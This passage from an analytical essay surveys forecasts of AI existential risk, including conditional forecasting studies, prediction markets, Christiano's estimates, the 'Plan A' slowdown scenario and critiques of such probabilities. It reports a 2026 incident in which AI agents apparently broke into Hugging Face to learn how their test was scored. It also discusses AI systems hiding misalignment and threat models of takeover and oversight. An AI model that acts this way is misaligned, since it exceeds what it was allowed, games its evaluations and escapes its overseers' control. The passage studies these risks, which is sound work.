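| Governments restrict computing power | Policy | Not asked | 0.1% |

Technical questions mattered most for the experts. The superforecasters gave more weight to visible harm, and their highest-scoring question was about a million deaths followed by a poor response. They gave this only a 6% chance, but on average it would multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 23. This suggests that some sceptics rely heavily on society's ability to learn from a disaster, as do people who expect a large accident to lead to a ban.

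The scores are very uncertain because only four to six experts rated each question, and one person's strong opinion accounts for much of that 6.3%. None of the differences between questions was large enough to rule out chance.

The highest-scoring technical question is also a poor measure of technical failure, because it resolves "yes" either if human-level AI exists but is misaligned or if nobody has built human-level AI. Experts said that a "yes" would raise their estimate of the risk by half on average, while superforecasters said it would lower theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have taken the absence of aligned AI as a sign that there would be no human-level AI of any kind, in which case the two groups were thinking about different futures.

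The mixed question about high spending on AI has a similar problem. A "yes" would roughly quadruple the experts' estimate of the risk, but it combines difficult engineering with political neglect, so their answers don't show how much each contributes.

Policy questions can score low because the event is unlikely, even if it would change the risk a great deal. If an expert puts the risk at 17%, gives a strong treaty a 5% chance, and thinks it would cut the risk to 5%, the question of whether the treaty will happen scores only about 0.8%, even though the treaty would remove more than two-thirds of the risk. The question about an arms race scored low for a different reason. Experts thought an arms race fairly likely, at 38%, but said it would raise the risk by only about a tenth.

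The study included very few questions purely about policy, and the one about computing power came from a public forecasting site rather than the interviews. The superforecasters generally learned little about extinction from popular questions on such sites. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as the popular ones. This is a reason for caution about treaty forecasts on these sites, since traders and forecasters may predict a treaty accurately without learning much about whether humanity will survive.

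Seven of the superforecasters also estimated the risk for every combination of four events: AI restricting many people's movements, money or votes; cheap extinction-level viruses; AI seeking power and having to be shut down; and the million deaths followed by a poor response. By then their average estimate had risen to 0.94%, because two of them had become more worried. If all four events happened, it would rise to about 10%, still lower than the experts' existing estimate.

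The institute has since put the most informative questions to the public through Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). A related play-money market, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, gives prices for AI risk under different answers to such questions. At one point the price was 4% if there was an AI catastrophe before 2050 and the response was adequate, compared with 8% if AI had not taken control of people's money, votes or movements by 2030. These prices suggest that traders value a competent response, but they're weak evidence. A better test will come in 2030, when researchers can ask the original participants whether they changed their minds as much as they had predicted.

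### A market on why AI might turn out well

None of these projects asked people how much technical work and policy would each contribute to survival. The closest is a Manifold market that Yudkowsky created, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, in which traders use a play currency called mana to bet on why the outcome would be okay. The market runs until 2200. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can.

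An outcome counts as "okay" only if existing people don't die or suffer some other awful fate, and the future contains at least 20% of the value that humanity could have achieved with a superintelligence that did what people would want on full reflection. Since that value could include settling much of the universe, a pleasant future can still fall short. In *Arguably the most important topic*, a discussion of the market, one commenter objects to counting hundreds of galaxies full of flourishing humans as a loss. Yudkowsky replies that the threshold is "arbitrary and personal".

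Two saved copies of the Manifold market show different prices. One lists 559 traders and the other 593, so the second is presumably later. Neither gives a date for its prices, although both include a note from July 2025.

| Reason for an okay outcome | 559 traders | 593 traders |
|---|---|---|
| J: Something like current training methods produces a kind AI | 17% | 19% |
| C: Alignment is easier than Yudkowsky predicts, and the leading developers have time to solve it | 15% | 9% |
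| M: AI systems successfully do the alignment research | 13% | 9% |
| K: A new kind of AI, much easier to align, overtakes current methods | 9% | 6% |
| I: Progress is gradual enough for safe experiments | 8% | 18% |
| A: The world prevents powerful AI until people can enhance themselves or find another safe path | 7% | 3% |
| B: A tremendous effort delays AI until alignment is solved | 5% | 6% |
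| O: Early AI makes civilisation wiser and better at coordinating | 5% | 5% |
| Something not on the list | 8% | 16% |

In the copy with 559 traders, four technical reasons (J, C, M and K) total 54%, while the two that depend most on worldwide coordination (A and B) total 12%. In the other copy, the totals are 43% and 9%. Option I, which also describes a way for technical work to succeed, rises from sixth place in the first copy to second in the other. Including it makes the technical totals almost equal, at 62% and 61%. Traders seem to have changed their minds more about how alignment would succeed than about whether it would be the reason.

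However, some options don't fit neatly into either technical work or policy. Option B needs a delay and a technical solution, and option O could lead to either. The list also names more technical reasons than political ones, which could inflate the technical total through the unpacking effect. Some of the technical options involve little deliberate safety work. A reader who sorted an earlier set of prices judged that 74% of the probability on the named reasons belonged to futures that relied mostly on luck.

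One trader commented that the market would predict poorly because "you can't collect if you're dead", but this is a less serious problem here than for a bet on extinction. Every option pays only if the outcome is okay, so the prospect of extinction makes them all less attractive and needn't change their relative prices. The long wait is a bigger problem, because a trader who spots a mistake could have to leave their mana in the market for decades to profit from correcting it. A second trader advised someone to sell and bet on questions that would be settled sooner. The market also seems easy to move. One person reported pushing option E, in which an AI with strange goals happens to create a good future, from 1% to 8%.

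Most importantly, each price is conditional on AI turning out okay, so it doesn't measure how likely that is. To find the chance that AI turns out okay because of worldwide coordination, a trader would have to multiply the 12% by their own probability of an okay outcome. A trader who puts that probability at 50% would get 6%, and one who puts it at 5% would get 0.6%.

Even those figures would leave out some futures in which policy prevents a catastrophe. If a ban on superintelligence held forever and humanity lived on safely, the future might never reach 20% of its possible value. Cappelen and colleagues would count that ban as a route to survival, but that future wouldn't qualify as an okay outcome in this market.

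## Estimates published by individual researchers

Unlike the traders in Yudkowsky's market, some researchers have published an estimate of the overall risk and explained how it depends on engineers, governments or both. Each estimate is the opinion of one person or a small group, so it can't show what the field believes. These estimates are useful because their assumptions are easier to see than those behind a survey median.

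### Christiano and the meaning of "no effort"

In 2023 Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, published a set of linked estimates. They are now mainly of historical interest, but few people have stated so clearly which risks their total includes. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces them with diagrams. In the estimates, "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

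| Outcome | Probability | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build, 7% from later systems that AI builds |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% from takeover, 9% from other causes, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from takeover, 9% from the other deaths, 15% from other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

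Christiano asked readers to treat these percentages as having half a significant figure. He said he might answer 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next, usually without having learned anything new. Only the 15% estimate had much to do with his work, and he advised readers not to defer even to that.

All the estimates assume that people make a realistic effort to reduce the risk. In the discussion that followed, a commenter suggested splitting the total into two parts: the risk if AI governance is absent or mostly ineffective, and the chance that society responds well enough. The commenter put the first at 95% or more.

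Christiano first answered that takeover might be 50% likely with no policy effort, compared with his estimate of 22%. He then corrected himself, saying that the 50% applied only to systems that humans build, for which his estimate was 15%, and assumed no effort of any kind to avoid takeover. Because that condition rules out safety engineering as well as regulation, the 35-point difference doesn't measure what policy adds. If nobody ever made any effort, he thought eventual takeover might be 80–90% likely.

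He also doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent condition. He imagined a world where police forces and armies would still buy AI systems and use them to enforce existing laws, but legislatures wouldn't pass a set of new laws against AI.

The commenter then explained that the 95% was for futures in which people try but do too little. Catastrophe is almost certain by definition in those futures, since only luck can prevent it. The estimate also leaves out the futures that Christiano found quite plausible, in which companies make AI safe because customers want a good product and no further measures are needed. Much of the gap between 50% and 95% therefore exists because the two estimates are for different questions.

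The two did disagree about the technical problem. The commenter was confident that superintelligence would be far harder to align than to build, and that a small team would eventually be able to build it in secret. Christiano had found no persuasive argument that takeover was a strong default. He suggested that anyone sure the problem was real and hard might double his figures, which would put the probability of takeover at 44%.

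When someone asked how much more worried he would be if every alignment researcher quit, Christiano said his predictions depended on how hard the problem would turn out to be and had little to do with current alignment research. He didn't know whether models would pretend to be aligned, whether models trained to answer easy questions honestly would also be honest about hard ones, or how much intellectual work AI would do before it could take over. There is now some evidence about the last question. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026, so AI already does a good deal of skilled work without being able to take over. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to use AI for safety research. Honesty on hard questions is more difficult to test, because people often can't check the answers.

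### Risk at different levels of political effort

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. It presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, compared the plan with several alternatives. His estimates are taken second-hand from *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a column on a consultancy's website. Hamamoto wrote the column with help from AI, although he says a person checked it against the original documents.

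| Plan | What the United States does | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's programme to gain time for safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies through regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | Leaves it to the leading laboratory to spend some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
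| D | Races, with at least 1% of resources spent on safety | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

This table separates the two factors that most estimates combine. The chance of avoiding takeover mostly reflects technical success, given the time and resources each plan provides. The last column is about politics and gives the range of answers from five of the authors. Lifland estimated the outcomes assuming that each plan starts in early 2029. He is "very much not confident" in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D.

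Using the midpoint of each range as the probability of that plan gives an average takeover risk of about 61% across the five plans. Nobody has published this figure as their own estimate, and it mixes Lifland's opinions with those of his colleagues. The table is more useful for comparing changes. Moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower the overall risk by 4.7 points (0.10 × 0.47). Research that raised the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan D by ten points would lower it by 2.5 to 5 points, because Plan D is only 25–50% likely. By these estimates, a point of political progress lowers the risk about as much as one to two points of technical progress, though the table does not show how much effort each would take.

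Policy matters so much here because it gives engineers time. Under Plan D, about a year passes between AI that can automate coding and AI that could take over, and researchers do 200 person-years of safety work in that time. Under Plan A, they have about six years and do a million person-years of work, half the amount that safety researchers were asked to imagine as "enough" in the 2021 survey.

In the scenario described in *Introducing Plan A*, developers stop in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as the best human experts. They use the time, about ten years, to have these systems work on alignment in guarded data centres, where AI from other companies and countries monitors everything they do. Safety therefore depends on oversight at first and on alignment only later. In the final stage, AI itself does much of the work, and a co-author of the scenario concedes in the discussion of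 *AI 2040* that making AI good enough at philosophy for this "may be very difficult".

The authors' estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover range from 70% to 81% under Plan A, but from 10% to 55% under Plan D. The lowest figure for Plan D comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the project, and the highest from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research. The disagreement is mainly about how well alignment goes when people hurry. Replacing a race with Plan A would reduce the risk by at least 60 percentage points on Kokotajlo's estimates, but by at most 26 on Greenblatt's.

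Kokotajlo and Greenblatt disagree similarly about Plan C. Kokotajlo puts the risk of takeover at roughly 70% and Greenblatt at about 20%. By their estimates, a few months of extra caution by one company would lower the risk by about a fifth for Kokotajlo and by more than half for Greenblatt. The comparison is rough because the figures for the two plans come from separate documents with slightly different assumptions.

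In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview, Kokotajlo explains why he thinks a few months would be too short. A capable system might realise that it is misaligned and hide this until it no longer needs to, so developers can't find every error by testing. They may also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart training with a different design. If only humans did the research, he thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough. With a billion honest AI researchers thinking a hundred times as fast as people, the work might take a few years.

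Kokotajlo thinks people would probably solve alignment if they carried out Plan A really well, but all things considered, he expects that they won't solve it in time. He would count as an optimist in a survey that covered only whether alignment is solvable. The interview gives a 5–20% chance of Plan A "or something like it", slightly above the range in the table, as expected for a broader event. He cites a risk of about 15% of total catastrophe even under Plan A. This is lower than any of the authors' estimates of takeover under that plan, perhaps because he doesn't count every takeover as a total catastrophe.

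### Why Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a halt

thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Soares, who calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen but doubts that it would work as written. He expects people who study alignment with the help of AI to settle on wrong answers. In his view the right answer is probably that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and he thinks people would be unlikely to listen. He would prefer an indefinite international halt, called Plan S in the scenario, which he says "has a shot".

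His pessimism rests on an argument from his and Yudkowsky's book and its online supplement. Training rewards behaviour, and many motives can produce the same behaviour. If developers train an AI to paint a barn red, it may end up wanting smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks. Any of these wants would produce a red barn while the system is weak, but a far more capable system could satisfy them in ways that have nothing to do with barns. They compare this with evolution, which gave people drives that used to result in children. People now use birth control and entertainment to satisfy many of those drives without having children.

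They also argue that engineers usually solve hard problems by trying things and fixing what breaks, but that with superintelligence they can practise only on weaker systems, and their methods then have to work on one they have never tested. Yudkowsky doubts that AI can do the alignment research for them, because a system clever enough to solve alignment would already be dangerous. He also doubts that people could recognise a correct solution, since they can't yet tell whether he or Christiano is right.

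The book's critics answer that developers, unlike evolution, can aim at the motives they want and train a system in many different situations. Researchers could also use each generation of AI to study the next, and people could check the results, since confirming that an idea works is often easier than finding it. This reply seems strong for systems near the human level. It is weaker for a large jump in ability, where a method's earlier successes are less evidence that it will work again.

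The argument makes it hard to say what evidence should change Yudkowsky and Soares's minds. If the behaviour of weak systems reveals little about superintelligence, friendly chatbots shouldn't reassure them much, nor should the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 add much to their worries. Soares does think research under Plan A might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to halt.

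*Introducing Plan A* expresses sympathy for a halt and says that it might be better than Plan A. It recommends Plan A in the expectation that a halt would collapse within a decade or so, after which the race would resume with less alignment research done. It cites nuclear treaties as evidence. START and its successor lasted a few decades, but Russia and the United States let the last of these limits expire in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years. Someone might also train a dangerous system on hidden chips, or on ordinary university hardware once chips and algorithms improve. Alexander concludes that people should get what they need from an agreement within a decade or two.

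According to the scenario's authors, the choice between the plans depends on how durable an agreement would be and how hard alignment is. Lifland gives no figures for a halt, but his other estimates show how the two interact. Suppose that a halt either holds forever or collapses into Plan D. If it holds with probability h, the chance of avoiding takeover is

h + (1 − h) × 0.25

This equals Plan A's 72% when h is about 63%. On Lifland's numbers, a halt less likely to last would be worse than Plan A. But someone who gave technical work a 5% chance under Plan A and no chance in a race would prefer a halt with only a 6% chance of lasting. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore prefer an international halt without thinking that governments are likely to keep one.

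### Five ways to avoid catastrophe

One critique of their book puts the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6%. It lists five things that could prevent a catastrophe and estimates the probability of each, given that the earlier ones have failed.

| What prevents the catastrophe | Chance | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Present training methods avoid catastrophic misalignment | 70% | 27% |
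| Better methods solve alignment | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near-miss persuades people to shut AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI can't kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

The estimate is the product of five probabilities, 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026. It is one of the few published estimates with separate values for technical success and for a political response after technical failure. It puts the chance that technical work succeeds at 91% if somebody builds such agents, and the chance of a shutdown at 60% if technical work fails.

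The critic's estimate of the risk would be 29% with no chance of technical success and 6.5% with no chance of a shutdown, so it depends mostly on technical success. Anyone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's view of alignment but accepts the three rows that don't concern it would put the risk at 29%. Carlsmith and Soares disagreed most about what happens after developers deploy misaligned systems, but the critic and Soares seem to disagree most about alignment itself.

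The total is less certain than its two significant figures imply. Later in the text, the critic calls the chance of a shutdown about even, which would raise the risk to 3.2%. If ordinary training has already failed to make AI safe, that is also a reason to expect other methods to fail, since the methods the critic hopes will work include more training of the same kind. Lowering the third row from 70% to 40% doubles the risk to 5.2%. A system that resists all these methods might also be good at hiding, so fewer near-misses would be discovered. If that lowers the chance of a shutdown to 30%, the risk rises to 9.1%, three and a half times the original figure.

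After learning that people could probably run an AI model on a personal computer, the critic lowered the chance that AI can't kill everyone from 30% to 20%. This raised the total from 2.3% to 2.6%.

The critic says it would count against the second row if today's models considered taking over the world in the reasoning they write out before answering. If present methods led to catastrophic misalignment, this should already have happened, and the critic knew of no case. The July attack wasn't a bid for power. METR's August 2026 report concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their test was scored. But nobody had asked them to break into another company, so the case for trusting ordinary training is weaker than it was. The attack also supports the critic's expectation that smaller incidents will come before a catastrophe. It doesn't test the 60% estimate, because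 the critic expected only dramatic incidents to lead to a ban.

### Researchers who expect technical work to succeed

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, finds it plausible that misalignment of the kind that threatens humanity "just doesn't happen by default". According to Shah, evidence for this would be that people could redirect an AI by changing its instructions, as they can with a chatbot, all the way to superintelligence. AI systems would also never start to scheme, and developers would never have trouble with systems exploiting systematic mistakes in how people supervise them. If the agents in July attacked a company to learn how their test was scored, they came close to exploiting supervision in this way. That would count against the idea that alignment won't be a problem at all, but not against the idea that people can solve it.

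Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* argues that even if people can't solve alignment, they can find ways to catch and fix misalignment. Developers would make it a top priority to build and test safeguards that let them change course after training a misaligned system. This route to technical success depends on oversight and requires less confidence in training than Shah's hopeful case does.

The Hugging Face attack, which took place between 11 and 13 July, was a partial test of this idea, though for a different company. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. OpenAI then moved to contain them. People did catch and correct the misbehaviour, as the strategy is meant to ensure. But Hugging Face noticed first, and a week's delay could be too long with a system that could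 copy itself or hide its tracks.

A technical plan that depends on many conditions can fail even if each is likely to hold, and so can a long argument for catastrophe. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* examines a plan, which it attributes to Google, to use AI for alignment research, and lists eight conditions that must all hold. If each had a 90% chance given the others, the plan would work only 43% of the time. The post recommends plans with alternatives built in. One of the eight conditions already has alternatives, since it holds if developers can align the first AI researcher, if its misalignment is easy to spot, or if it doesn't need to be aligned. If each alternative had a 50% chance and they were independent, the condition would hold 87.5% of the time. They probably aren't independent, since a deceptive system would be both hard to align and hard to catch.

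People who are optimistic about technical work can still be uncomfortable with the risk. One safety researcher presented a plan with a 10–20% chance of AI takeover but later called the plan unacceptable. The researcher had come to feel that such a risk was low after spending so much time arguing with people whose estimates were far higher.

### Catastrophe after technical success

More than half of Christiano's 46% comes from causes other than AI takeover. War, terrorism and similar causes contribute 9 percentage points, and another 15 come from mistakes people might make during very rapid change, such as driving themselves crazy or making unwise commitments. If AI doesn't take over, which he thinks has a 78% chance, the probability that humanity still ruins its future is 24/78, or about 31%, which is higher than his 22% probability of takeover. Eliminating only the risk of takeover could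 therefore still leave a large chance of catastrophe.

Lifland's estimates have a similar gap. Even under Plan A, 30 of every 100 futures avoid takeover but don't turn out great. Under Plan D, only 10 of the 25 futures that avoid takeover are great. The rest may only be mediocre, but the scenario includes some severe outcomes. If superintelligence does exactly what its owners want, a president or chief executive could use it to become a dictator. Countries might also start a war to prevent another country from gaining that much power.

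Another danger is what researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which companies and governments come to depend on AI instead of people, and each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it. The economy may eventually no longer need human workers or respond to human wishes. This could happen without a dictator or a disobedient AI. One researcher puts the overall risk at 20–30%, mostly from complicated systems of many AIs and an economy that has separated from humans. The researcher expects engineers to align individual systems well enough to prevent any one of them from taking over. The researcher also assumes substantial efforts to avoid catastrophe, and would expect catastrophe to be the usual outcome if those efforts were small.

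These estimates depend heavily on what counts as permanent. A commenter on *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* imagines an immortal dictator whom AI keeps in power for a thousand years. This future is terrible, but humanity might still recover from it, so it is neither good nor irreversibly ruined. Another researcher, whose estimates otherwise resemble Christiano's, gives less weight to catastrophes that don't involve an AI takeover, because they think the world is robust and seriously derailing it would take active effort.

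Policy can reduce or increase some of these dangers even when it has no effect on alignment. Plan A requires companies to publish their research and lets many of them catch up, partly so that no single group controls the best AI. Plan B merges the American laboratories' work into one project under the president. Both give engineers more time than a race does, but Plan B also concentrates power. A treaty forecast that covers only whether governments will slow AI down would miss this difference.

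It is less clear how much anyone can do now about the dangers that remain after alignment. One commenter on Christiano's estimates suggested that working on these dangers could be unusually valuable, because they seemed about as likely as takeover and far fewer people were working on them. Another replied that they come later, when people will have enormous amounts of superhuman AI labour to help, so work done today may make little difference.

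## The dispute over what the numbers mean

Christiano asked readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, saying that governments shouldn't rely on such figures at all. They don't object to academics making these forecasts or companies using them privately. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by stopping a company from releasing an AI model openly, owes those people a justification, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't provide one.

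### Past cases, theories and hunches

A forecaster could justify a probability by pointing to past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a different comparison group might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. People have proposed comparing AI catastrophe with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons helps anyone judge whether superintelligence is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

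A reliable theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of very large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how much dust would ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some researchers use comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, but these estimates rest on assumptions much shakier than the physics of asteroids. They also don't address the loss of control.

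The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the experts' estimates of extinction from AI ran from 0.25% to 12%. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Participants' written reasons included speculation that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster, or might leave Earth alone and look for resources in space.

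Averaging the forecasts doesn't remove a bias that most forecasters share. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect there is one, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and because a high P(doom) has become a sign of commitment among safety researchers. But the AI Impacts survey found the same 5% median among people who had hardly thought about the subject, so these two effects can't fully explain the estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, arguing that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions.

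### Why a good record may not help

People often trust forecasters with good records even when they can't explain a prediction. But skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a successful election forecaster's prediction of an imminent alien landing would not be a reason to believe it.

They also make a mathematical argument. Suppose forecaster F always knows and reports the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same, except that G exaggerates every risk below 1% by reporting it as 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of F outscoring G under a common logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating small risks.

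This conclusion is too strong. The totals are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, which makes the comparison depend much more on luck. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either rule, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Severe exaggeration is easier to detect. Someone who gives each of 500 unrelated events a 1% chance should expect about five to happen. If the true chance of each is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, an outcome with a probability of only 0.7% (0.99^500) on the forecaster's own figures.

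The alien example still holds after this correction, because a forecaster could be excellent at predicting 500 rare events in finance or the weather and still know nothing about superintelligence. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy also had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think scoring rules encourage high estimates. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect an unsure forecaster to choose the upper end of their range. But they say in a footnote that the rule rewards the mean of the range, which needn't be an exaggeration. For example, someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2% should bet as if it were about 1%.

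### Refusing a number still leaves a decision

The best-known defence of these probabilities, the blogger Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, is older than the critique. Alexander points out that everyone accepts statements such as "people probably won't land on Mars before 2050". Listeners will want to know how unlikely the landing is, and a percentage is more precise than "very unlikely". He also describes a team of forecasters who give a president's impeachment a 17% chance. Alexander sees no reason to deny that 17% is the chance of impeachment if an oil trader makes better decisions with that number than with any other.

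Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him about the principle, but they object that AI forecasts haven't earned the same trust. His example doesn't address this objection, because the trader can check the team's results every year.

Numbers can also expose mistakes that words like "negligible" and "worrying" would hide. In one reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, a Metaculus staff member imagines someone who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, gives a crippling AI-assisted cyberattack a 1% chance, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because the attack alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's total.

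The strongest reply is that governments have to decide with or without a number. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of damage. The rule breaks even when

p × 0.5 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

so p is 0.2%. A government that rejects the rule because nobody knows p behaves just as it would if it believed that p was below 0.2%.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government may reject a rule because it can't justify the rule to the people it would burden. They also distrust this kind of calculation when the stakes are enormous, because if extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, even the smallest probability can justify any sacrifice, as in Pascal's argument for believing in God. They don't think officials understand the numbers either. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist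 because her P(doom) was only 15%.

Yet they also make forecasts. They claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting on their essay asks how they can be confident of this if the evidence is too thin to support anyone else's predictions.

Some people treat uncertainty itself as a reason for a low P(doom). *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* describes conversations in which Alice gives a high P(doom) and Bob calls her overconfident because the future is hard to predict. It suggests that they may be equally uncertain but disagree about what happens by default. If AI goes well unless something unusual happens, doubt about any particular disaster should lower P(doom), but if it goes badly unless people solve a hard problem, doubt about whether they will solve it should raise P(doom).

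*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* tries to avoid needing a precise figure by calling for precautions and urgent research if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology they can't be confident of surviving. This condition is easier to meet than a 1% chance of catastrophe, because the technology might turn out to be safe. But someone still has to judge whether the chance is 1% or one in a million, and the principle doesn't specify how much precaution would be enough.

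### When the record fits both theories

Alexander writes that someone with no knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, though he adds that nobody is in that position. The 50% depends on how the person lists the possibilities. An even split between "AI destroys the world", "AI greatly improves it" and "AI changes little" gives destruction a 33% chance.

Evidence usually leads people to similar probabilities, even if they started with different ones. In 2026 an essayist argued that this doesn't happen with unprecedented catastrophes, and called the probabilities of such events "non-canonical". A probability is canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks agree on it, given the available evidence. The chance that a particular asteroid hits Earth is canonical because astronomers accept the same laws of motion, and each new observation of the asteroid's path is direct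 evidence of whether it will hit.

The argument uses Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds between two theories:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one theory divided by its probability under the other. If both theories predict the evidence equally well, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

Suppose there are two theories of AI. On the "hard" theory, systems behave well until they are powerful, and the risk of catastrophe is 80%. On the "easy" theory, the risk is 2%. Anna initially gives the hard theory a 70% probability, and Ben gives it 10%. Her overall risk estimate is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 2%, or about 57%, while his is about 10%.

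| What they have seen | Anna's risk | Ben's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 57% | 10% |
| Ten quiet years, which both theories predicted | 57% | 10% |
| Then a warning sign ten times as likely on the hard theory | 77% | 43% |
| Then a second, independent sign of the same strength | 80% | 74% |

After ten years of data, both have reasoned perfectly and neither has changed their estimate, so their numbers still describe the beliefs they started with. The last two rows show what would bring their estimates together. The essayist recommends that opponents agree in advance on which events would precede a catastrophe and what each would mean, and suggests as one such event an AI illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing resources.

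People need to agree on what an event would mean, because those with different theories can draw opposite lessons from it. If an AI finds thousands of unknown software flaws, one person may see a dangerous ability and another a chance to repair the software. The Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project had already looked for events that could bring forecasts closer together, but one of the best it found would have narrowed the typical gap by only about one percentage point.

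One commenter objected that astronomers whose planet had never been hit could still tell that a moon-sized object would destroy it. The commenter added that there is already a great deal of evidence about algorithms, economics and politics, and that an ideal reasoner could use it to settle the question of AI. The essayist answered that people debating AI, unlike the astronomers, don't agree about the mechanism.

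The mathematics is sound, but it rests on the disputed assumption that the record barely favours either theory. Some people make predictions that events could contradict, as the critic with the 2.6% estimate did about what today's models write in their reasoning. The evidence may be weak and slow to arrive but still have some value.

The essayist's second argument is about how to define the event. To calculate a probability from simulated futures, a computer needs a test for which ones count as catastrophes. If the catastrophe is a permanent loss of humanity's potential, no test can be perfect, because it has to stop after a finite time and humanity might recover later. Suppose 100 simulated futures include 10 extinctions and 20 dictatorships that last more than a century, and 12 of the dictatorships fall within 1,000 years. A test that stops after 100 years gives a risk of 30%, one that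 stops after 1,000 years gives 18%, and one that counts only extinction gives 10%.

Forecasters can avoid this problem by asking whether humanity will be extinct by 2100, which has a definite answer. But this narrower question leaves out some of the futures they most want to prevent.

### What Ord's one in ten includes

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one-in-ten chance that unaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He starts from what he takes to be the expert view, about a one-in-two chance that AI agents will outperform people at almost every task in that time. If a catastrophe requires such agents, his estimate implies a risk of about one in five once they exist.

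Ord says that his figures already allow for substantial efforts to reduce the risks, and that they would be much higher under business as usual. People often quote the one in ten as if it were the business-as-usual figure. Ord compares the situation to heading for a game of Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun and expecting to remove one before pulling the trigger. This would cut the risk from one in three to one in six, and it refers to all existential risks together.

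McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, shows how much a risk estimate can depend on the amount of alignment work assumed. He guesses that the risk might be 90% or more if superintelligence were built without any alignment work, and 50% if it were built in 2022. He assumes in both cases that somebody builds superintelligence, so his guesses aren't directly comparable with Ord's.

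McAleese calls Ord's figure conditional on significant effort, but Ord describes it as his best guess after accounting for humanity's likely response. The two probabilities can differ. If a serious response were 80% likely, and the risk were 5% with it and 30% without it, the total risk would be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. That equals Ord's figure, but the risk given a serious response would be only half as large.

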